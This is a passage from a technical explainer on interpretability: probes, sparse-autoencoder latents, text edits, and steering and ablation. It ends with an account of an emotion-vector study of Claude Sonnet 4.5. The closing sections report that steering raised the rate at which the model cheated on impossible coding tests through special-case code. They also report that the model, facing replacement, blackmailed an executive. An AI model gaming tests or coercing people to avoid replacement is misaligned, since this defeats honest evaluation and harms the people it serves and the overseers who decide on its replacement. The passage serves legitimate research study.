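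To find nuisances, a researcher has to check which properties go together in the probe's own training set, as well as which ones usually accompany the concept. In the Amazon reviews, negations appear in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Yet when Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance agreed with the opinion 90% of the time, the median $\text{CF}_N$ was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

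### Choosing a less sensitive probe

A researcher with food labels but no edited reviews can still choose a better probe. One way is to compute each probe's AUROC for service only on reviews in which food and service disagree, and pick the probe with the highest value. Under $s_2$, good service with bad food scores 1 and bad service with good food scores $\alpha$. The gap is only $1 - \alpha$, so with noisy scores, a probe that gives food a lot of weight makes more mistakes on these reviews. The probe must also be accurate on ordinary reviews, because a probe that detected only bad food would have a perfect AUROC on the reviews in which food and service disagree.

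This rule lowered $\text{CF}_N$ on Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54 for service and from 0.22 to 0.13 for occupation, compared with choosing the most accurate probe. Average AUROC fell by at most 0.012 in any setting. An alternative rule picked, from the most accurate probes, the one whose scores least predicted the nuisance when the target was the same. It was less reliable and slightly raised the sensitivity to negation.

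Klein got the best results by adding a probe that removes the nuisance from the activations. It estimates how activations differ between good and bad food within each class of service, projects out those directions, and then fits a logistic regression. When these probes were among the candidates, the disagreement rule always selected one, and $\text{CF}_N$ fell to 0.34 for service and 0.03 for occupation on Qwen. This is a large improvement with almost no loss of accuracy, but the service probe still isn't a clean measure of service, because its score moves a third of the way when only the food changes.

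Klein studied only linear probes on two fairly small models, not SAE latents. Latents have no labelled training set that could contain such a correlation, but the two sets of texts someone compares to pick out a latent can contain one.

### "Reasoning" latents that respond to phrases

Several research groups have looked for latents that represent reasoning by comparing texts that reason step by step with ordinary texts and taking the latents whose activations differ most. But step-by-step texts also contain many stock phrases, such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, edited texts to test whether these latents respond to the reasoning or to the phrases. In their main experiments, they tested the 100 latents that differed most in each of 14 combinations of a model, a layer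 and a set of reasoning texts.

For every latent, they found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of these, typically three, into ordinary 64-token passages and compared the scores with those of unedited passages. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens and kept the strongest effect. Adding up their counts gives 1,400 tests:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Tests | Share |
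|---|---|---|
| Large (at least 0.8 SD) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8 SD) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5 SD) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

Across the 14 combinations, 45% to 90% of latents had at least a small effect. Results were weaker for two older Gemma 2 models, where at most 8% of latents had large effects.

These results show that many of the latents need no reasoning to become active, but they don't show that a few tokens account for the whole difference. In one combination, the average score was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the insertion closed only about a third of the gap between medians. The comparison also lacks a control with three random tokens inserted, which would disturb the passage too and might activate some latents by themselves.

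Ma and colleagues then examined 248 latents on which the inserted tokens had a negligible effect. For each one, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the latent detected and wrote two kinds of text to show that the latent didn't track reasoning. The first kind matched the guessed pattern but contained no reasoning, and it counted as a success if it scored above half of the latent's highest score on the reasoning samples. The second kind paraphrased a reasoning text that had strongly activated the latent, and it counted as a success if it scored below 5% of that highest score. Gemini had up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind.

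None of the 248 latents qualified as a "genuine" reasoning feature. One was active on a passage that begins by examining the provided numbers and then subtracts the 4 stickers Jane gives away from her 7. It was inactive on a paraphrase with the same subtraction that opened with "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic". It was also active on first-person text about stocking a break room with coffee beans that used the words "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly".

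SAE training may favour such cues. Suppose that reasoning texts share one cue with strength 1, while the reasoning itself has a total strength of 1 spread over 100 directions at right angles to one another, with 0.1 in each. In the simplified SAE that Ma and colleagues analyse, the penalty on scores subtracts a fixed amount from each score and sets any score below that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue keeps a score of 0.8 and all 100 reasoning scores become zero. This is a possible explanation, but it doesn't show how their particular latents formed.

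The count of 0 out of 248 is less decisive than it looks, because the test measures whether a language model can find a few counterexamples in up to ten rounds, not how often the latent is wrong on normal text. A fairly good reasoning latent could fail it. Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One that is supposed to contain no reasoning describes working out whether a car's tyres need air, which many people would call reasoning. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification, so independent human ratings would help.

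If a paraphrase stops a latent from activating, that is strong evidence against a simple label like "reasoning" for that latent. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by this kind of comparison, so the model may still represent reasoning across many latents at once.

### Mapping a direction before naming it

The same edits can show what moves a direction that has no label. The insertion test already works this way, because the tokens come from the latent's own activations. For latent 20,417, a researcher could take 50 complaints that score well above zero, change one property at a time, and average the changes. Suppose the results are:

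| Edit | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Replace neutral words with synonyms | −0.1 |
| Change billing to delivery, in the same tone | −0.2 |
| Add a sentence of neutral detail | 0.0 |
| Make the tone calm, with the same facts | −0.9 |
| Remove any mention of earlier messages | −2.6 |

Topic and length hardly matter. Tone has some effect, but the score depends mostly on whether the customer has written before. This would fit complaint B, whose author had written three times, and the tenant's fourth letter among the top passages. "Repeated requests without an answer" is a better first label than "anger", though people would be unlikely to think of it from reading angry texts. The researcher should then test the label on new complaints, because it came from the first 50.

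It is best to make each edit in both directions, because an SAE latent can't go below zero. Removing a property from a text that already scores 0 will never have a visible effect. Combinations matter for the same reason. Suppose that anger and earlier messages each add 4 to the encoder's sum, and that the bias is −4:

| | First message | Third message |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0 |
| Angry | 0 | 4 |

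Removing either property from the angry third message lowers the score by 4, so each seems to account for all of it. Adding either one to the calm first message doesn't change the score, so neither seems to matter. Only the full set of four texts shows that the latent activates only when both properties are present. The researcher could also look at the encoder's sums before the cutoff (−4, 0, 0 and 4), which show that the two properties have equal effects.

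### Edits that change too much

All of this assumes that an edit changes only what it is meant to, but language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this using reward models, which give a text a single score for quality. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that they began with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the rise may not be due to the new first letter.

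To fix this, Reber and colleagues rewrite the text a second time, restoring its original property, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of the film review began with a vowel again, had no typos, and still scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Over many reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimate from one rewrite became less accurate as the typos increased. The procedure should also be useful for scores along a direction, although they didn't test it on those.

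Rewriting a text twice cancels a side effect only if the effect is the same in both directions, and some aren't. In Klein's Amazon reviews, removing a negation can strengthen an opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad", and adding one often weakens it, as when "one-of-a-kind" becomes "not ordinary". Rewriting twice would not remove that difference. Two other language models judged 12% to 22% of a sample of negation edits that had passed Klein's filtering to be wrong in some way.

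For some properties, there may be hardly any edits that change nothing else. Klein also swapped the group mentioned in online comments to test whether a toxicity score depended on it. But if a comment says that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, naming a different couple changes the accusation. The two judges accepted only 13% of one set of swaps and 29% of another, and Klein left these results out of the main analysis.

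Even perfect edits test only the confounding factors that the researcher thought to edit. Suppose a service score equals $T + \alpha N + \beta M$, where $T$ reflects the service, $N$ reflects the food, and $M$ is whether the reviewer found the prices fair. Editing the food comments measures $\alpha$ but not $\beta$. A researcher could remove all influence of food from the probe and still report better service when reviewers found the prices fair.

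## Testing a direction by changing the model's activations

Editing complaints can show what raises the score on latent 20,417, but not whether the model uses the latent. Suppose the model answers complaint B with an unusually long apology. To find out whether the latent contributed, a researcher can keep the complaint the same, change the activations while the model runs, and see whether the reply changes.

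### Steering and ablation

The researcher runs the model up to one layer, changes the activation vector at one or more tokens, and lets the later layers continue from the changed vector. The output is then compared with that of an ordinary run. In steering, the change consists of adding a multiple of the direction. With the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation vector (1, 3, 0), which scores 3, adding twice the direction gives

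$$(1, 3, 0) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2, 4.6, 0)$$

and the score rises to 5.

Ablation removes something instead. To ablate the direction, one subtracts the direction multiplied by the score. This leaves (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which scores 0. To ablate a set $S$ of SAE latents, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, subtract only what the latents contribute to the SAE's reconstruction:

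$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i \, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. If a latent has the direction above and a bias of −2, its activation on (1, 3, 0) is 1, so ablating it leaves (0.4, 2.2, 0). That vector still has a dot product of 2 with the direction, so ablating a latent can remove less than ablating its direction. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zero, which keeps the vector closer to what later layers usually receive.

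Ablating a latent on complaint B subtracts its contribution to the activations, which shows whether that contribution affected the reply. If the latent is inactive on B, there is nothing to subtract and the reply can't change. Steering adds more of the direction and shows the effect, even on a text where the latent is inactive.

### Responding to the input without affecting the output

A direction can predict the output perfectly and still have no effect on it. In a minimal example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, two entries of an activation vector are always equal, and the rest of the model uses only the second. The first entry therefore predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't change the output.

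*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows both halves of this gap in SAE latents for the Gemma 2 models. For each latent, the paper lists the 20 tokens its direction would promote most if converted directly into token scores. The latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of a token on the list.

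One latent in layer 8 was active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect on a story about a woman, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The input score of 0 means only that the words that activate this latent aren't the hair words it promotes. It might, for example, be active on words that often come just before "hair".

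Few of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones. When they kept only latents with high output scores, steered texts contained about twice as many of the intended words, while discarding latents at random didn't help. How easy an SAE's latents are to interpret is a much weaker guide to how well it steers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares 90 SAEs and reports a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between interpretability and usefulness for steering.

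The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best one for changing it. In the earlier example, one feature pointed along (1, 0) and another along (0.3, 0.954), and scoring with (1, −0.314) measured the first without interference from the second. But steering by adding (1, −0.314) would raise the first feature by about 1.1 and also lower the second by 0.33. Changing only the first feature requires adding (1, 0).

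### Latents that match a feature but never activate

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) examined this gap in a small artificial model whose true features are known. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if a latent's direction has a high cosine with it, ignoring sign. Bal called such a match causally inert if the latent never activated when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but 2 of the matches were inert despite cosines above 0.999. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of 18 matches were inert.

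(Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, 77% of the features that passed the threshold in a poor SAE. It comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matches were inert, but only one of those 17 had actually passed the threshold.)

The near-perfect inert matches occur because the model had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, like (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A latent along (1, 0) matches both features if one ignores the sign, but its encoder turns negative values into zero, so it is active only for the first. Adding a negative multiple of its direction still produces the second feature. In the five cases Bal found, steering moved the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the others on average. The name "inert" is therefore misleading, since these latents are very effective for producing the second feature even though they can't detect it.

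Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a matching latent, even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those 7 was inert. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### What observed activations leave open

One might hope that enough activation data would show which latents matter. Guo and colleagues prove that it generally can't. Suppose a researcher has observed two prompts, with activation vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs of 1 and 3. At least three rules fit these observations:

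| Rule for the output | First prompt | Second prompt | Effect of adding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| First entry plus 10 times the second | 1 | 3 | +10 |
| First entry minus 10 times the second | 1 | 3 | −10 |

The second entry was 0 on both prompts, so the data don't show how the output depends on it. Every correlation, probe or significance test gives the same result under all three rules, but steering has a different effect under each. The proof generalises this to any intervention that moves the activations, on average, partly outside the range of differences seen in the data. It assumes that the rest of the model could respond in any way to unobserved changes.

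Real activation vectors have thousands of entries. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the differences within a group could cover at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. A larger set of prompts would cover more. The proof also concerns what can be learned from the data alone, whereas anyone with the model's weights can compute its response directly.

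They do this with the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the change in the output per unit of change in each entry of the activation vector. One backward pass through the model computes the whole list. The dot product of the gradient and the planned change predicts the effect. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.25, 2) and an ablation subtracts (0.6, 0.8, 0), the predicted change is

$$-0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.25 - 0 \times 2 = -0.1$$

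This is exact for very small changes and approximate for larger ones.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that uses only activations and outputs had selected 39 latents as important for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent was an edit a quarter as large, but it raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been making "Turkish" less likely. The gradient predicted both effects quite closely.

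Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required a contrast in favour of gradients. The effect was smaller on two similar prompts. Ablating the same latent raised the probability of "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for Lebanon and of "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for Italy, and the top answer never changed.

The results for single latents in four models are better evidence. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe's figures look worse than guessing because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever a latent was inactive there, which counted as an error. A fairer version, which averaged scores over tokens, still gave predictions with the opposite sign to the gradient's for about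 half of the latents in the two Gemma models, 40% in GPT-2 and 17% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Correct averages can still give a wrong prediction of what ablation does. Suppose a latent is inactive on nine prompts, where one more unit of it would raise the output by 1. On a tenth prompt its activation is 10, and each unit lowers the output by 1. The average activation is 1 and the average effect per unit is +0.8, so multiplying them predicts that ablation would lower the output by 0.8 on average. But ablation changes only the tenth prompt, where it raises the output by 10, which is an average rise of 1 across the ten prompts. Accounting for how activation and effect vary together across prompts reversed the predicted sign for 4% to 26% of the latents Guo and colleagues examined, depending on the model.

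They also used gradients to choose sets of up to ten latents and ablated them on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, these sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation. This is partly expected, since they chose the sets for the size of their effect. The advantage over the method from the Turkey example was less certain because its interval included zero.

### Truth, hallucination and braking

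Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked SAE latents by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Ablating latents that were on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The contrast was smaller (12% against 8.5%) when latents were ranked on half of the data and tested on the other half. Still, removing the probe-only latents changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones did. So a truth score can fall substantially while the answers hardly change.

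The flips didn't make the model more honest either. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and 4 changed from "false" to "true", regardless of which answer was correct.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (ICML 2026), Vicentino looked for a way to make a model refuse questions about things it doesn't know. One SAE latent in Qwen3.6-27B separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it had no effect on whether the model refused appropriately.

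Ablating 200 latents at once did have an effect, 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of random sets. For known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%, so the model answered slightly more often but was always wrong. With only 8% correct to begin with, there was little room to measure a loss of knowledge, but calibration clearly did not improve. Beating a random control shows that an intervention has a specific effect, but researchers still have to check what that effect is.

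Amplifying a direction sometimes has the effect you would expect from the inputs that activate it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a driving model tested on images edited to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or pedestrian. Latents that became more active after these edits also tended to increase braking when amplified. These were the latents that responded most to the edits, and a driving model has to brake for such things, so the agreement may not extend to language models.

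### Labels based on what a latent does

A label based only on the texts that activate a latent describes its inputs and may miss its effects on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of describing those effects. The method that takes less compute converts the latent's direction straight into word scores and lists the words it would most promote or suppress. It skips the layers between the latent and the output, so it only estimates the effect. The other method amplifies the latent on 32 short random texts and records which words become more or less likely. In both methods, a language model then turns the list of words into a label.

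For one feature, the activating texts were about competition in business and finance, while amplifying the feature promoted the concept of war. Neither description is wrong, but it takes both to suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

To compare the labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified each latent and two random ones, and asked a language model which of the three sets of generated text fitted the label. For one group of Gemma 2 latents, it picked the right set 49% of the time with labels from activating texts and 55% to 57% with the two kinds of output-centred label, compared with a third by chance. Labels from activating texts were better for predicting which inputs activate a latent. Combining the methods gave the best results on both tests. The output-centred labels also helped to find inputs that activate some "dead" latents, for which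 none had been known.

Suppose amplifying latent 20,417 makes the model more likely to write "sorry" and "apologies". Together with the edits described earlier, this result would suggest a label like "repeated requests without an answer, which call for an apology". It would help explain the long reply to complaint B, but it would not support the claim that B contains more anger, because an apology is also a sensible reply to a patient customer who has written three times.

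### Large steps

Adding a large multiple of a direction gives the later layers a vector unlike any they normally receive, so the output may reflect damage to the model's processing. Even the "hair" latent made the model repeat "hair" endlessly when Arad and colleagues amplified it too much. The usable range can be small. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports that the best strength was about half the typical size of a layer's activations, and that a single value that worked across prompts was hard to find. In tests on models that process images and text, *Revis* (2026) reports that performance fell rapidly once the steering strength exceeded 0.5 on its scale.

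The gradient's predictions also become less accurate as steering gets stronger. They were fairly accurate when Guo and colleagues steered by a latent's maximum observed activation. At five times that amount, the actual effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents.

Amplifying a latent can make a model worse in general, which can easily be mistaken for an effect of the latent's concept. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying a refusal latent made a model more resistant to harmful requests but worse on standard benchmarks. Amplifying an unrelated philosophy latent also lowered performance, and the model once claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. If amplifying a "fear" latent made a model worse at arithmetic, the researcher would therefore need to show that amplifying an unrelated latent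 at the same strength did not, before attributing the drop to fear.

Tiwari and colleagues checked whether ablation had damaged the model. It still answered "true" or "false" every time, their main ablation removed only 5.7% of the activation vector's length on average, and next-token probabilities changed little overall. These checks are useful, but a model can give well-formed answers and still be impaired in ways that a true-or-false question wouldn't reveal.

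### Opposite effects and missing effects

An average effect can hide inputs that respond in the opposite way, as with Klein's food edits. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes how researchers steered a model on questions about gun rights. The average moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a significant fraction of the questions moved the other way. The same note describes an SAE latent that seemed important for working out which of two people receives an object, but mattered only when the names came in one particular order.

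Reporting the spread along with the average would reveal many of these cases. Trying many subgroups to find the one that explains the spread, however, brings back the problem of multiple tests. The safest way to test a claim about complaint B is to intervene on complaint B itself.

A missing effect is also hard to interpret. Suppose the length of an apology depends on whichever of two latents is more active, and both have an activation of 4. Ablating either one changes nothing, because the other is still at 4, but ablating both would shorten the apology. Steering with more latents isn't reliably better, though. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several ways of ranking latents and reports that, with all of them, steering didn't consistently improve as more top-ranked latents were added. Some of the added latents had little effect or worked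 against the intended change.

### Features of the data or features of the model

Some interpretability researchers doubt that methods like SAEs look for the right directions. These methods search for patterns in the activations of one layer. Activations are computed from text, so they contain patterns from the text whether or not the model uses them. Suppose a model reads a parcel's weight and its postage and uses each for a separate purpose. Heavier parcels cost more to send, so the two are correlated in the activations. An SAE might learn a latent for "heavy parcel with expensive postage" even though the model never uses that combination.

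Training for sparsity can also favour the wrong units. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. Latents for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" would match this computation, but two of them would be active on every object. An SAE would tend to learn latents for "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle" instead, because that set is sparser, with only one latent active on each object.

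Sometimes the activations alone don't show which direction matters. For example, a weighted sum of ten neurons' activations might approximate the square of a number, and later layers might use only that sum. The ten activations vary in other ways too, and one can't identify the sum without looking at the weights that use it.

Interventions can identify directions that the model ignores completely, because changing them has no effect. They work less well for directions that only partly match the ones the model uses. If "red" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), a "red square" latent points along (0.71, 0.71). Adding it raises the "red" value by 0.71, so a later layer that uses only colour will respond. The experiment would show a real effect even though the model has no separate unit for red squares.

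Others reply that this hardly matters if people can understand the latents. Knowing that a model represents a red square is useful even if the model handles colour and shape separately, and one can recover the effect of "red" by combining the effects of "red square" and "red circle". The sceptics answer that one could equally well rebuild every feature from the raw neurons, so being able to recover the right units later is a weak defence. This comparison seems too harsh, because people can interpret at least some latents but can rarely interpret raw neurons.

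Both sides see promise in methods that also use information about later layers, such as training an SAE to preserve the model's output as well as its activations. The sceptics doubt that current versions solve the problem. Their evidence is mostly constructed examples, which show that the mismatch can happen but not how often it does. In the complaints example, the mismatch matters most when someone goes from describing the text to explaining the model. A "heavy parcel with expensive postage" latent could be useful for sorting the shop's mail and still be a poor explanation of the model's reply.

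## Emotion vectors in Claude: a comparison followed through

Anthropic's comparison of drug doses comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) apply most of these tests to one set of directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models. They conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour, but they don't claim that it feels anything.

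### Building vectors from stories

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This produced 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

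Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion vector is the average over that emotion's stories minus the average over all emotions. Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the "angry" vector can't differ from the others just because angry stories were more often about certain topics.

The vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the directions along which the model's activations varied most, taking enough to account for half the variance. They removed these directions from every emotion vector. If a vector were (3, 4, 2) and the neutral dialogues varied mainly along the third entry, removing that direction would leave (3, 4, 0). Their main findings also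 held without this step.

The correction can remove only what varies among the neutral dialogues, such as whether a text contains code. The prompt for those dialogues ruled out emotionally charged topics, so the removed directions probably don't include danger or running out of money, which tend to accompany fear and desperation. Banning emotion words from the stories doesn't make their circumstances alike either. In one "desperate" story, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he is about to be arrested, while in a "calm" one, a cook goes on chopping vegetables after hearing that the head chef has retired.

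Stories about different emotions also differ in vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well vocabulary alone can identify a story's emotion. He gave every word a fixed vector based on the words it usually appears with, and averaged these vectors over each story, ignoring word order. The original stories are not public, so he used 709 stories on 12 emotions, written by another language model from the same prompt. On new topics, difference-of-means directions built this way separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Even the vector for the emotion word alone, built without any stories, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. Recognising the emotion in such stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents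 anything beyond word associations.

### Two prompts that differ in one digit

Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors cannot test another of the study's experiments, in which a quantity changes but the wording stays nearly the same. In one template, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the "afraid" score rose as the dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) increased from safe to dangerous.

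Sofroniew and colleagues examined a similar pair in detail. In the first version, a user says they feel really great, have just taken 1,000 mg of Tylenol and are no longer in pain, and asks for help getting more. The second version changes only the first digit of the dose, making it 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening.

At that digit, the "terrified" score shows no clear systematic difference between the two prompts in early layers. In later layers the score is higher for 8,000 mg, including on the words after the dose, which are identical in both prompts. The gap peaks sharply at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. The model therefore has to combine the digit with the drug, the unit and the rest of the message before the scores clearly differ.

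This excludes some readings of the score but not others:

| What a higher "terrified" score might mean | Does it fit the result? |
|---|---|
| The prompt contains more words about fear | No, the words are the same |
| The user says they are afraid | No, they say they feel great both times |
| The digit 8 itself raises the score | Unlikely, since early layers show no clear difference |
| The prompt contains a larger number | Yes, from this pair alone |
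| The situation is dangerous | Yes |
| The model is about to write a worried reply | Yes |
| The model is in a state that works like fear | Yes |

The reading about larger numbers is the easiest to test, by comparing 1,000 with 8,000 in a sentence where the larger number is harmless, such as one about steps walked in a day. The last three readings are harder to separate because an overdose is dangerous and also calls for a worried reply. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the score on the user's words as the model's "situational assessment".

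There is good evidence that the score at the colon is related to the coming reply. In eight other conversations, the user's mood differed from the mood one would expect in the reply, as when someone says cheerfully that they will drive all night without sleep. The emotion scores at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those at the colon (r = 0.11). Scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average scores over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. This also explains an odd result from another test, in which the "loving" vector was active at the colon for all 12 user messages, including one about a break-in, because a caring reply was coming in every case.

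In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the study's first experiments on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Hong varied the number in six templates and checked four emotions in each. The score rose or fell as expected in 19 of 24 cases. The trend was strong in 20 of the 24, so at least one strong trend was the opposite of what was expected. Hong labels these scores as cosines, but some reach 2.0 and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so they are presumably projections. The replication makes it less likely that the dose result is specific to Claude, but it doesn't help to decide whether the score reflects danger, a worried reply or fear.

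### Steering the model's preferences

To find out whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the words describing the activity activated each of the 171 vectors. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

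The researchers also tested whether the emotion vectors influence the model's ratings of activities or only correlate with them. They steered the model on half of the activities by adding one vector at a time to the tokens that described them. "Blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points would raise an activity's chance of winning an even matchup from 50% to about 77%.

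They did this with 35 vectors, which gave two numbers for each: the original correlation between its score and the ratings, and the average change in ratings when they steered with it. These two numbers correlated at 0.85, so the vectors that scored highest on preferred activities generally also made activities more preferred. This is strong evidence that the vectors contain something the model uses when it chooses.

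The correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence for 35 separate emotions. The direction along which the 171 vectors differ most runs from unpleasant to pleasant. It accounts for 26% of their variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of the emotions' pleasantness. If only this shared component affected the model's choices, pleasant vectors would raise the preference ratings, unpleasant ones would lower them, and the correlation of 0.85 could still appear. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports the same component in other models, with correlations with pleasantness of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this structure surprising and expect that a simple word-embedding model might show it too.

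The steering was also strong, at half the average length of the model's activation vectors. Hong did not reproduce the result in Llama, finding a correlation of −0.962 instead of 0.85, so vectors with higher scores on preferred activities made the steered activities less preferred. Hong attributes this to positive emotions making Llama avoid unsafe activities so strongly that the average fell. Hong seems too generous in counting the size of the correlation as confirmation of a robust causal structure, because the average changes ranged only from about −5 to +1 Elo points, and 5 points change the chance of winning an even contest by less than one percentage point. Hong also had to guess several details that the original study didn't specify and steered at a single layer, so the different result could come from a flawed replication rather than a difference between the models.

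### Steering towards cheating and blackmail

The next experiments used much weaker steering and examined more specific behaviour. In seven coding tasks, the model had to pass tests that no honest solution could satisfy. One task was to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in 0.0001 seconds, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The model could admit that this was impossible or cheat. One way to cheat was to notice that the test lists rose in equal steps, check ten entries for this pattern, and use a formula that gives wrong sums for most other lists.

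The model cheated about 5% of the time when Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.1, or a tenth of the average activation length, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. Both rates come from steered models, so this fourteenfold increase is not a change from the ordinary model. On the list task, the ordinary model cheated 30% of the time, which rose to 100% when they added half as much of the vector and fell to 0% when they subtracted it. "Calm" had the opposite effect, with cheating falling from about 65% to 10% as they moved from subtracting the vector to adding it.

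In another test, the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22% of the time. At a strength of 0.05, adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%.

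A shared pleasant–unpleasant component can't explain the blackmail results, because adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less likely. Adding a little of the "angry" vector made it more likely, but with more, the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to use as blackmail. The differences between the vectors therefore affect what the model does.

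It is unclear whether "desperate" is the right name for the difference. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector in the coding task, the model cheated more, but its writing showed no clear signs of desperation. When they subtracted the "calm" vector, the model cheated and used capital letters as it asked itself whether it was "supposed to CHEAT". Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that an emotion representation can change behaviour without visibly affecting the text. But a direction that represents "all honest options have failed" could also make the model cheat more without making its writing sound desperate.

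### A probe that passed its test and failed on ordinary text

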